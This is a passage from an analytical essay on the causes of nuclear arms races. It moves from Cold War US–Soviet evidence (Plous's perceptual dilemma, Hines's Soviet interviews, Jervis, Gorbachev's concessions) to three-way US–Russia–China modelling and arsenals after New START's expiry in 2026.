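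Krepon replies to the critics that the two sides competed throughout, though not in lockstep. He sees action and reaction most clearly in the missile defences and multiple warheads of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and again in the missiles in Europe. Because the two sides had different forces and timetables, their responses were rarely immediate or similar in kind. He adds that Wohlstetter's real complaint was that the United States was not competing hard enough.

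There is also evidence that later American policy aimed at more than preserving deterrence. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance in its favour during the 1980s talks that led to the 1991 START treaty. That motive is temptation rather than fear, so it counts against McNamara's account as well as the institute's.

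### Services, laboratories and contractors

McNamara's 1967 speech contained a second explanation that has little to do with the rival. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial, quotes him on the "mad momentum" of new nuclear weapons. He said that if a weapon works well, pressure comes from many directions to buy far more of it than is sensibly needed. In the early 1970s, the German political scientist Dieter Senghaas similarly argued that arms programmes had an *Eigendynamik*, a momentum of their own, because each superpower responded mainly to its own institutions and to the picture of the enemy those institutions had built up. Gray thought this theory was almost as simple-minded as the one it replaced.

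The details of American programmes partly support Senghaas. The Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. Officials defended the plan by pointing to the Soviet threat, but according to Gray the figure of 200 was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who did not want the force to look like a first-strike weapon. Gray also cites Desmond Ball, who traced the figure of 1,000 Minutemen to bargaining among McNamara, the Air Force and Congress. Air Force commanders had wanted several times as many. The political scientist James Kurth noticed that large aerospace firms tended to receive a new contract at about the time an old one ran out, which suggests that keeping production lines open affected the timing of orders.

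Domestic pressure explains the size of the American missile force in the 1960s better than fear of a Soviet lead does, because that fear had no basis after 1961. Fear better explains why the programmes began and why Congress was so willing to pay for them.

Technology matters most in the case of multiple warheads and accuracy. Herbert York, who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, blamed the race on "technological exuberance". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives a more careful account in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He shows that accurate missiles were not inevitable, because guidance laboratories had to persuade the armed services that greater accuracy was possible and worth having. The services wanted it to different degrees and for different missions. On this view, momentum came from people who kept winning arguments about funding that they could have lost. The Soviet defence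 around Moscow gave supporters of multiple warheads a good argument in the 1960s, but the programme survived after the 1972 treaty more because the services and laboratories had found other uses for it.

Domestic explanations of Soviet behaviour seem strongest for the 1970s. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in quality, but that the number of weapons came mainly from the needs of a huge defence industry that depended on continuous production. This helps to explain why Soviet production continued after the country could retaliate securely. It explains much less about the turn from air defence to missiles in the early 1960s, which came within a few years of the Soviet Union learning how far behind it was.

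The thin American missile defence of 1967 is the case that fear of the rival explains least. McNamara opposed missile defence and, according to the Office of the Historian, told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for saying so. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that Johnson discussed the question with the military chiefs and several scientific advisers. Once the Soviets were known to be defending Moscow, Johnson came under heavy pressure to follow suit, and Time's *The Missing Card* describes the thin system as his middle ground between no defence and a full one. It would have covered 15 to 25 cities, and officials expected people in other cities to demand the same protection.

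## What leaders said they wanted and feared

The archives contain much more evidence of what officials expected the other side to build than of how they ranked the possible outcomes. Both governments may build weapons in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or deadlock, so telling these games apart requires knowing that ranking.

### The perceptual dilemma

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, checked the usual assumption that the superpowers were in a prisoner's dilemma. Plous surveyed the United States Senate and, in place of Soviet leaders, "surrogate" political elites. The study also reviewed political declarations from both countries.

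Each side's answers suggested that it seemed to like mutual disarmament best but believed that the other would most like to arm alone. This does not fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would most like to arm alone. Plous called it a perceptual dilemma, which the table shows using the payoffs from the earlier stag hunt.

| Outcome for a state | Its real payoff | What its rival thinks the payoff is |
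|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | −2 | 2 |
| Both build | −3 | −3 |
| It refrains alone | −10 | −10 |

Misjudging one of a rival's payoffs is enough to start a race. A state that thinks its rival would gain 2 by building alone expects the rival to build whatever happens, so it builds too and gets −3 instead of −10. The rival makes the same mistake and also builds. Each then sees the other building, as it expected, and has no reason to doubt its belief.

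The belief does not have to be firm. With these payoffs, building is the better choice once a leader thinks the belief is more than about 22 percent likely to be true. A senator who thought the Soviet Union probably preferred disarmament could still have had good reason to vote for new missiles.

Concessions should work better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, because they correct the mistake that keeps the race going. Plous tested this in a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), using a computer-simulated arms race. The simulation compared a strategy that matched the other side's moves throughout with one that cooperated unconditionally for a period before it started matching. The opening concessions raised cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment supports unilateral concessions only if the real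 race was a perceptual dilemma, a question Plous returned to in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993).

### Whether to believe the answers

Politicians have reasons to say they want disarmament whichever game they are in. A senator who wanted the United States alone to arm might not have admitted it in a survey, and the Soviet declarations were cheap talk.

An honest answer can also mislead, because a senator might rank complete, fully inspected disarmament first and still vote against every treaty a president could negotiate. Senators' answers about Soviet aims are probably closer to what they believed, since they had little reason to hide distrust of Moscow in 1980s Washington.

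Australians surveyed about the superpowers saw the race differently. Researchers questioned parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups, and their answers fitted a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma. Many thought both countries were aggressive. The respondents had less reason to flatter either side but also knew less about what either government wanted.

### What Soviet officials remembered

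Interviews with former Soviet officials are a better check on the declarations. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) reports interviews with generals, military analysts, missile industry managers and Communist Party staff, which he began in Moscow in 1990. Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst, asked them the same questions and tried to interview them separately. The Pentagon study that Trachtenberg and colleagues quote on Soviet production came from the same interviews.

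Almost all of the Soviet leaders said they had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. They pointed to its accurate multiple-warhead missiles, its refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and the missiles it placed in Europe in the early 1980s, which could reach Soviet command posts with very little warning. Memories of the German surprise attack of June 1941 influenced all their planning.

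*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes how a weakness in the American missile force alarmed Soviet commanders. Satellite photographs showed missile silos with little protection, close to one another and to their control centres. The commanders concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

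James Schlesinger, a former American defence secretary, told Hines that the Soviets had believed the United States would not attack without provocation. This looks like the mistake Acheson made about China in 1950. But one of the Soviet interviewees, who had run the country's main missile research institute, partly agreed with Schlesinger, saying that by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had enough intercontinental missiles that it did not expect an American attack. The two accounts are compatible if Soviet officers thought the Americans were trying to acquire the ability to strike first but would not dare to use it.

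The fear had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya point out that American war plans consistently included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming. Soviet commanders wanted the same option for the same reason, though they understood how destructive a nuclear war would be. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens, and a general who was there remembered Brezhnev trembling when asked to press a button.

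All this fits the perceptual dilemma, but the same people's statements about superiority do not. Raymond Garthoff, an American specialist on Soviet policy, had judged in 1982 that Soviet leaders no longer sought superiority. General Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff, told Hines that they had sought it, "just as the U.S." had. Another analyst said the Soviet Union officially adopted the idea of parity only after 1985.

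According to Hines, Soviet strategists wanted superiority mainly for safety. They thought a balance between equals could not last, because new technology kept changing what each arsenal could do, and they wanted their side to be the one ahead. They estimated that by the early 1980s greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of American nuclear forces.

A government that thinks this way can be in a prisoner's dilemma without wanting to conquer anyone. It values a lead, m, above the cost of building because it sees no other way to be safe. It might keep building even if it learned that its rival was peaceful, since the rival could change its mind or make a breakthrough. This evidence suggests that the Soviet leadership of the 1970s would not have happily settled for equality, whereas the perceptual dilemma assumes that both sides would have.

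Hines thinks the Soviet Union would probably have kept building even if the United States had cut back, partly for this reason and partly because of its defence industry. At one point it was developing 12 intercontinental missiles at once. Industry officials opposed reductions because they would put people out of work. One general said the armed forces realised they "had been taken over by the enemy" when Dmitrii Ustinov, who had spent his career overseeing arms production, became defence minister in 1976.

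Officers had an obvious motive to blame the industrialists for an excessive build-up, but Hines found that the industrialists also remembered the military losing most of these arguments. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was still not entirely persuaded that industry had decided how many missiles to build. The interviewees also could not know how Moscow would have responded if the United States had shown restraint.

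The interviews also contain errors of memory. One party official cited the American MX missile as a reason for Soviet fears in the mid-1960s. When Hines objected that the programme began in the 1970s, the official said Hines was wrong. Most of the interviewees were advisers and planners rather than the politicians who made the final decisions.

Soviet leaders disagreed about nuclear strategy. Defence Minister Grechko favoured large numbers of missiles and the ability to strike first, while Premier Kosygin forbade officials even to discuss pre-emption. American officials also disagreed about Soviet aims. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought Soviet leaders accepted parity, but Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought they did not. Plous's model gives each country a single ranking of outcomes, so it leaves out disagreements that could have changed what either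 government did.

### Jervis's test

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) treats a conflict as a security dilemma only if both sides are afraid and would otherwise be content with what they have. Each side would expand only where it thought its safety depended on it, and the main obstacle to a settlement would be fear of being cheated rather than a real disagreement.

He finds that the Soviet Union fails this test. Stalin pressed for gains in Iran and Turkey, and he approved the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950 because he was convinced the United States would not resist. He held back mainly where he expected strong opposition. His successors were less suspicious, but they thought the spread of communism was inevitable and that they had a duty to help it spread. When Kennedy proposed in 1961 that the two countries compete over ideas without touching each other's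 vital security interests, Khrushchev asked whether he meant that communism should exist only in countries that were already communist. If so, Khrushchev said, conflicts would be inevitable. In 1967 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that American policy was to preserve the status quo, which he considered impossible.

The United States would gladly have frozen the situation at the end of the Second World War. But its first official statement of Cold War aims, in 1948, called for reducing Soviet power and changing how the Soviet government behaved abroad. American leaders believed that a communist victory anywhere would encourage others, and that they had to keep proving their resolve. In Jervis's words, "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains", and Moscow saw those efforts as no different from expansion.

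Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides might give up expansion if they could be safe, but neither could reasonably offer anything that would make the other feel safe. He concludes that the root of the Cold War was at best a clash of social systems, and that even the best diplomacy probably could not have ended it while the Soviet Union kept its basic beliefs.

He judges the arms race less harshly. He thinks that after the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could retaliate, leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped to gain from superiority. More empathy and ingenuity could have moved them towards a bargain, but only once both gave up hoping for superiority. This agrees fairly well with what Hines heard. Two governments can therefore have a real political dispute and still build most of their missiles out of fear.

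Sorting motives into fear and greed is harder in practice than in the models, because the answer depends on how far back one traces a leader's reasons. Khrushchev seems to have put missiles in Cuba partly to press the Americans over West Berlin, which looks aggressive. But he wanted to press them there largely to prop up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which looks defensive.

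Jervis's own evidence gives some support to the view that the two sides missed chances to settle. A division of Europe that both could accept existed in outline by the early 1950s, yet they took almost 25 years to formalise it. Khrushchev told colleagues in 1957 that Soviet policy had stupidly driven Turkey and Iran towards the United States and Britain. Revisionist historians go further and put most of the blame on American expansion. Jervis notes that Soviet archives cannot refute them, because their claims are about American motives.

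*Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* argues that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, came to trust the United States partly because he understood that mutual fear was feeding the conflict. If so, Soviet policy changed at least partly because Gorbachev corrected a mistaken view of the United States, as the perceptual dilemma would predict. Jervis instead attributes the change to Gorbachev giving up the idea that world politics is a class struggle. Jervis's explanation seems to cover more of what Gorbachev did, because a leader who had only learned that the Americans were less dangerous than he thought could have kept supporting revolutions abroad.

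### Gorbachev's concessions

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Brookings (2016) counts 2,692 missiles destroyed by 1991. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

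In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd applies his theory of costly signals to Gorbachev's policies. In his model, a concession reassures only if a greedy state would refuse to make it. By this standard, the missile cuts alone were a fairly weak signal. The Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads that could reach the United States, so a greedy government might also have agreed to the cuts, if only to get the American missiles out of Europe.

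Inspection made the treaty more convincing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it was the first treaty to allow American inspectors onto Soviet soil, and Soviet inspectors could visit American sites in return. A government that expected a first strike would have been reluctant to let the other side inspect its missile bases. *Accepting Vulnerability* therefore treats agreeing to inspection as an act of trust, although inspection also reduces the trust a treaty needs.

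The troop cuts were probably the stronger signal. Jervis thinks the West had to assume the worst about Soviet forces in Europe because they were so large and were organised to attack. Those forces also kept Moscow's East European allies under control. A Soviet government that still wanted to threaten Western Europe or hold on to Eastern Europe would have lost much more by cutting these forces than one that wanted neither.

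Western and Russian scholars broadly agree that Gorbachev's policies were the immediate cause of the Cold War's end (Lebow 1999, *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*), but they disagree about why he adopted them. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, explains them through growing trust. The main rival explanation is that the Soviet economy could no longer support the competition. On that view, the Soviet Union made concessions because it had lost a test of endurance, and the Americans could learn more from them about its finances than about its aims.

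Economic weakness explains some of the Soviet concessions better than others. Destroying missiles the Soviet Union had already paid for saved little money, but discharging half a million soldiers could save a good deal. Economic weakness also does not explain the timing well, since the economy was already in trouble under Brezhnev, who made no comparable concessions. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, credits the success of arms control in these years more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to shifts in the balance of power.

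The two explanations can also work together. Suppose a state in a prisoner's dilemma gains 5 from a lead, spends 3 to build and loses 10 if it falls behind. If economic trouble doubles the cost to 6, the state would rather neither side built than build alone, so it has stag hunt preferences. It would still build if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of its rival building, so it would still need reassurance. But if it could retaliate securely and would lose only 4 by falling behind, it would do better not to build, whatever its rival did. A weak Soviet Union with a secure deterrent may therefore have needed very little trust to stop adding missiles. Its nuclear weapons could not control its allies, however, so the troop cuts, unlike the missile cuts, put its position in Eastern Europe at risk.

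## Three nuclear rivals: the United States, Russia and China

During the Cold War, American and Soviet planners could treat their rivalry as a contest between two states, because no other arsenal came close to theirs. China's build-up is changing that. Each of the three governments now has to consider two rivals, and some of the reassuring results from two-state models no longer hold when a third state is added.

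### A third state in Richardson's equations

If z is the third state's arms, the first state's equation becomes

dx/dt = k(y + z) − ax + g

Suppose all three states have a fatigue of 1, a grievance of 10 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival. Any two of them alone would settle at 25 units of arms each, as in the earlier example. Together, the three never settle, because each state's reactions to its two rivals add up to 1.2, which is more than its fatigue. If they start with no arms, their arsenals grow as fast as those of the earlier pair with k at 1.2, passing 250 units each by year 10.

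The third state makes this difference because the two that react to the first also react to each other. Suppose one state acquires 10 extra units and keeps them. A single rival would add 6, and the first state would want 3.6 more in reply, so the disturbance would die away. Two rivals would each add 6 at first, then respond to each other's increases until each had added 15. The first state would then face 30 extra units and want 18 more in reply, which exceeds its original 10.

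The result depends on who reacts to whom.

| Pattern, with fatigue of 1 | Stable if k is below | Where arms settle at k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | 1 | 25 each |
| Three states, each reacting to both others | 0.5 | Nowhere |
| Three states, two of which react only to the third | 0.71 | 79 for the third state, 57 for the others |
| Three states, each reacting only to its larger rival | 1 | 25 each |

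The present situation seems closest to the third pattern, in which the United States reacts to both rivals and each of them reacts mainly to the United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's state nuclear company has supplied the first fuel for a new Chinese reactor that could produce plutonium for warheads, though China insists the reactor is civilian. This supports the third pattern, because a Russian government that feared Chinese warheads would hardly have supplied the fuel. But the three-way balance would become unstable at k = 0.6 if Russia and China began to arm against each other just as strongly.

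Restraint is also harder in a stag hunt with three players. In the earlier example, a state built if it saw at least a 22 percent chance of its rival building. Suppose it now has two rivals, loses just as much if either gets ahead, and sees a 15 percent chance of each building. It would hold back against either one alone. But if the rivals decide independently, the chance that at least one will build is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent, so the state builds. It holds back only if it thinks each rival's chance of building is below about 12 percent.

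### Equality with two rivals at once

A state might want as many weapons as its two rivals combined, in case they fight together or one attacks after the state has used up its weapons on the other. If either rival insists on equality with that state, the two can both get what they want only if the third state has no weapons. For example, if the United States wants U = R + C, where U, R and C are the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, and Russia wants R = U, then C must be zero.

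Russia now has about 4,400 warheads and China about 620, so the United States would need 5,020 to match both combined. Russia would then build up to 5,020, the United States would need 5,640, and so on. Each round adds as many warheads as China has, even if China builds nothing more.

The problem has a solution if Russia will accept slightly less than equality, but the stockpiles required can be very large. The table shows the American stockpile at which both governments would be satisfied.

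| Russia accepts | China has 620 warheads | China has 1,000 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the American total | 3,100 | 5,000 |
| 90% of the American total | 6,200 | 10,000 |
| Only equality | No solution | No solution |

Counting the weapons that would survive an attack, instead of the totals, makes the problem easier only if the weapons are hard to destroy. Suppose each state wants 200 missiles left after an attack by all its rivals, and each attacking missile destroys an average of 0.4 missiles. Three equal states then need 1,000 missiles each, compared with 333 for two. If the average rises to 0.5, two states need 400 each, and no number is enough for three. A state whose missiles are on submarines that its rivals cannot find needs 200 whether it has one rival or two, or 400 if it wants a separate reserve for each of two rivals.

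### The three arsenals in 2026

The estimates in the table are for the beginning of 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

| Warheads | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 2,604 | 586 |
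| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 | 0 |

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025. The American stockpile stayed about the same. The estimate for Russia rose partly because of new information rather than new weapons.

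China's stockpile grew from about 600 to 620 warheads, slowly compared with its construction of launchers. Since 2020 it has built 320 silos in three desert fields and begun about 30 more in the mountains. Kristensen and Korda think it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though many of its silos may be empty. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of loading on that scale, although it could have happened when no satellite was overhead.

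The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It has stopped repeating an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, and it said in its 2025 report that production had slowed. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extrapolated both projections from the growth of 2019 to 2023. They estimate that China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads by 2030 but would have to produce more material to go much beyond that number.

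Earlier American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal were too high, as were the forecasts behind the bomber and missile gaps. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's eventual estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. That record is a reason for caution about forecasts for 2030, but this time the silos are visible, unlike the missiles of the missile gap.

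### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. American officials still judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it may have exceeded the warhead limit slightly for part of 2024.

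In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump declined. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said a week after the treaty expired that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

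Lavrov's promise resembles the strategy that sustains restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That strategy works badly when detection is slow, and the expiry of the treaty has made detection slower. Both countries can also deploy more warheads without building any, by loading stored warheads onto missiles that now have room for more, which is called uploading. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each country could add this way.

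| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

Bombers could be ready within days or weeks. Submarines would take many months because each has to return to port, and adding missiles to empty American silos would probably take years. If the United States and Russia loaded all the extra warheads they could, their deployed forces would nearly double. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead in such a race.

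One proposal is for the two countries to monitor each other by satellite, without inspectors. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but the number of warheads inside a missile is much harder to check. Uploading, which means adding warheads to existing missiles, changes only that number.

The United States and Russia had not opened negotiations on a new treaty by December. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained about the delay (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump wants a treaty that includes China. On 19 November he met Putin and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind, and the three agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps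 towards arms limits.

China had long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts. As recently as February, a Chinese spokesman had said China would not take part in disarmament talks for the time being, because its forces were not on the same level as theirs. Xi did not repeat the demand for cuts in his published remarks at Shenzhen, but it is too early to say whether he has dropped it or only left it out of one speech.

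Nuclear testing is another source of suspicion. In February an American official accused China of having carried out a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for larger ones. China denied it. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty had detected two small seismic events near the Chinese test site that day but could not identify their cause, and a Norwegian monitoring group said a natural earthquake was possible. The United States has published no further evidence. In Kydd's model, this is intelligence with a high error rate, so whether a government believes the accusation will probably depend on how much it already trusts China.

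### What China's build-up is for

China's government denies taking part in any arms race and says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but it has never defined that minimum. Outsiders therefore infer its motives mostly from its weapons. They disagree mainly over whether China wants a larger arsenal because it fears the United States could destroy its missiles and intercept any that survived, or because it wants leverage and status.

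Much of what China has built would help its missiles survive. The new silos are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach. China has launched early-warning satellites, probably five by early 2025, and its missile troops practise firing before incoming missiles land. In a 2021 exercise, umpires told a battalion that a missile would destroy it in five minutes, and the commander launched on the spot instead of trying to escape. Kristensen and Korda conclude that deploying a few warheads alongside such a warning system is probably meant to strengthen China's ability to retaliate.

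The number of warheads on each missile also suggests that China does not mainly aim to destroy American silos. A government with that aim would have a strong reason to load each missile with as many warheads as it could carry. China has been able to put several warheads on one missile since the early 1980s but did not do so until 2014, and it does not seem to have done so in the new silo fields. One of Jervis's safer worlds included single-warhead missiles in silos.

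But Kristensen and colleagues also point out that China already had launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, and no attacker could be sure of destroying them all. If a few surviving missiles are enough to deter, China did not need 350 new silos. Fear of attack explains the silos only if Chinese leaders think too few missiles would survive, or expect missile defences to stop most of the survivors.

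The evidence for leverage is strongest for shorter-range weapons. The Pentagon thinks that China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, and that they would suit the DF-26, an accurate missile that can reach targets across the region. Small warheads add little to China's threat to destroy American cities. They would be more useful for threatening limited nuclear strikes in a war over Taiwan, or for answering such strikes by the United States, which already has such warheads.

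Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, has a different explanation. As Semafor summarises it, Chinese leaders came to believe that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and they want to undermine American "confidence in its overall dominance". Zhao adds that many senior officials and experts in China do not know the government's nuclear strategy. What Chinese officials tell foreigners, including their more reassuring statements, is therefore weaker evidence of that strategy.

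Zhao's explanation mixes the two motives. A government that arms because it thinks weakness invites pressure fears being coerced rather than being hit by a first strike. It values a large arsenal for the impression it makes, so hiding a few more submarines would not satisfy it. Jervis had dismissed the idea that the number of warheads measures a state's power, but if Chinese leaders believe it, falling behind makes them worse off even when they can retaliate.

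American commanders have even said that China wants to equal or surpass the United States. The size of China's arsenal does not yet support this claim, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the present American stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues, citing a 2023 article by Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, also argue that the silos and warning satellites do not prove a more aggressive strategy, since the United States and Russia have long had both and call them stabilising.

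China's behaviour in negotiations is also hard to interpret. It held one round of nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, then stopped because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump said in November 2026 that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate and the 2,000 would come from the stockpile, the United States would keep about 1,700 warheads, more than twice as many as China. A government that wanted superiority would not sincerely make that offer, but the offer is consistent with all the other explanations.

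The wish for secure retaliation seems to explain the silos and submarines fairly well, and a wish for political weight helps explain why China wants so many. Fear of a disarming strike explains the small regional warheads least well.

Whatever China's motive, its silos affect Russia. To aim two warheads at each of the 320 silos in the desert, the United States would need 640, or 38 percent of the strategic warheads it now deploys. It could upload 640 more to avoid taking warheads away from Russian targets. Russia could not know that the added warheads were meant for China, since most of them could be aimed at Russia instead.

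### Missile defence and the weapons meant to beat it

Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, includes weapons in space. The Federation of American Scientists regards such a shield as incompatible with accepting that each side can destroy the other, and suggests that the United States could give up the shield's more ambitious parts in exchange for Chinese limits.

A missile defence of a given size matters much more to a small nuclear power than to a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American first strike would leave China with 50 usable warheads and Russia with 500, and that the defence could stop 40. China could then land only 10, while Russia could land 460. To be able to land 50 again, China would need 90 surviving warheads, and if only a tenth of its warheads survived an attack, it would have to build 400 more. A defence large enough to worry Russia could stop all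 of China's surviving warheads unless China built far more than 400.

Russia has instead pursued several new weapons, which Putin presented in 2018 as answers to American missile defence. Kristensen and Korda report slow progress on most of them.

| Weapon | How it would avoid a defence | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Glides and changes course at more than five times the speed of sound | Russia says it had equipped two regiments by 2023 |
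| Sarmat | Heavy missile that can carry many warheads | More than eight years late, with more failed tests than successful ones |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly around defences | Flew a claimed 14,000 km in October 2025, probably years from deployment |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-armed torpedo that travels under water | Claimed test in October 2025, and Russia launched the submarine meant to carry it that November |

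Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads, enough to overcome any defence the United States has built so far without these new weapons. The weapons make more sense as insurance against a much better defence later, as multiple warheads did for the United States in the 1960s. Prestige and the firms that design the weapons may also have influenced the decision to build them. Kristensen and Korda list corporate lobbying among the causes of nuclear modernisation in general, though they think the most important is probably the wish to keep a secure second strike.

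If Russia built Avangard in response to the American withdrawal from the missile-defence treaty in 2002, it took 21 years to equip two regiments. Most of the statistical tests would miss a response that slow. For example, a regression that allowed five years for a response would not have detected it.

### Whether the United States must match both

The argument in Washington is about what CNAS's *Charting the New Nuclear Age* calls the "two-nuclear-peer challenge". Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, supports Trump's decision to let the treaty expire. Russia had already stopped implementing it, so an extension would in effect have bound only the United States, which could soon face two nuclear peers. The article quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, as saying that limits from 2010 were no longer relevant in 2026.

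Democrats and Republicans have both considered a larger US nuclear force. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended a range of options for expanding it. In June 2024 an adviser to President Biden said the United States might need more deployed weapons within years if its rivals' arsenals kept growing. Biden's nuclear strategy that year did not order an increase.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START* makes the opposite case. In 2013 the Pentagon concluded that the United States could cut its force to as much as a third below the New START limits, or roughly 1,030 warheads, and still deter any adversary. The association argues that China's growth has not changed this, and that more American warheads would lead China to build faster. The claim about deterrence is easier to defend than the one about China's response, because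 the Chinese build-up began while the American force was stable and under a treaty limit.

Analysts disagree about how many warheads the United States needs against both Russia and China because they assume different purposes for those warheads. If the purpose is to retaliate, a second rival raises the requirement, but the United States does not have to match every warhead that rival builds. If the purpose is to destroy the rivals' forces before they can be used, which planners call damage limitation, each new Chinese silo adds one or two warheads to the requirement, and the United States faces the problem of matching two rivals at once.

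The Pentagon may be moving away from damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that a strategy review will give it less weight. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that with nuclear weapons on both sides, neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate". A congressional aide who favoured a larger force complained to NBC that the review contradicted Trump's position. Supporters of nuclear superiority think that threats to use a few small weapons are believable only if the United States would also win a larger exchange.

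The same review would give more emphasis to small nuclear weapons for regional wars, so it may shift the competition to those weapons instead of ending it. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its ships and submarines. Kristensen and Korda think this missile could, depending on its warhead, lead to the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996. American officials justify such weapons by pointing to Russian and Chinese ones, and Chinese planners could use the same argument for warheads of less than 10 kilotons.

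The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles. A freeze would avoid the matching problem because no country would be trying to match another's forces. But each government would have to accept the present ratios, which depend on what one counts. China has a sixth as many warheads as the United States, but its 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles slightly outnumber the 450 American silos.
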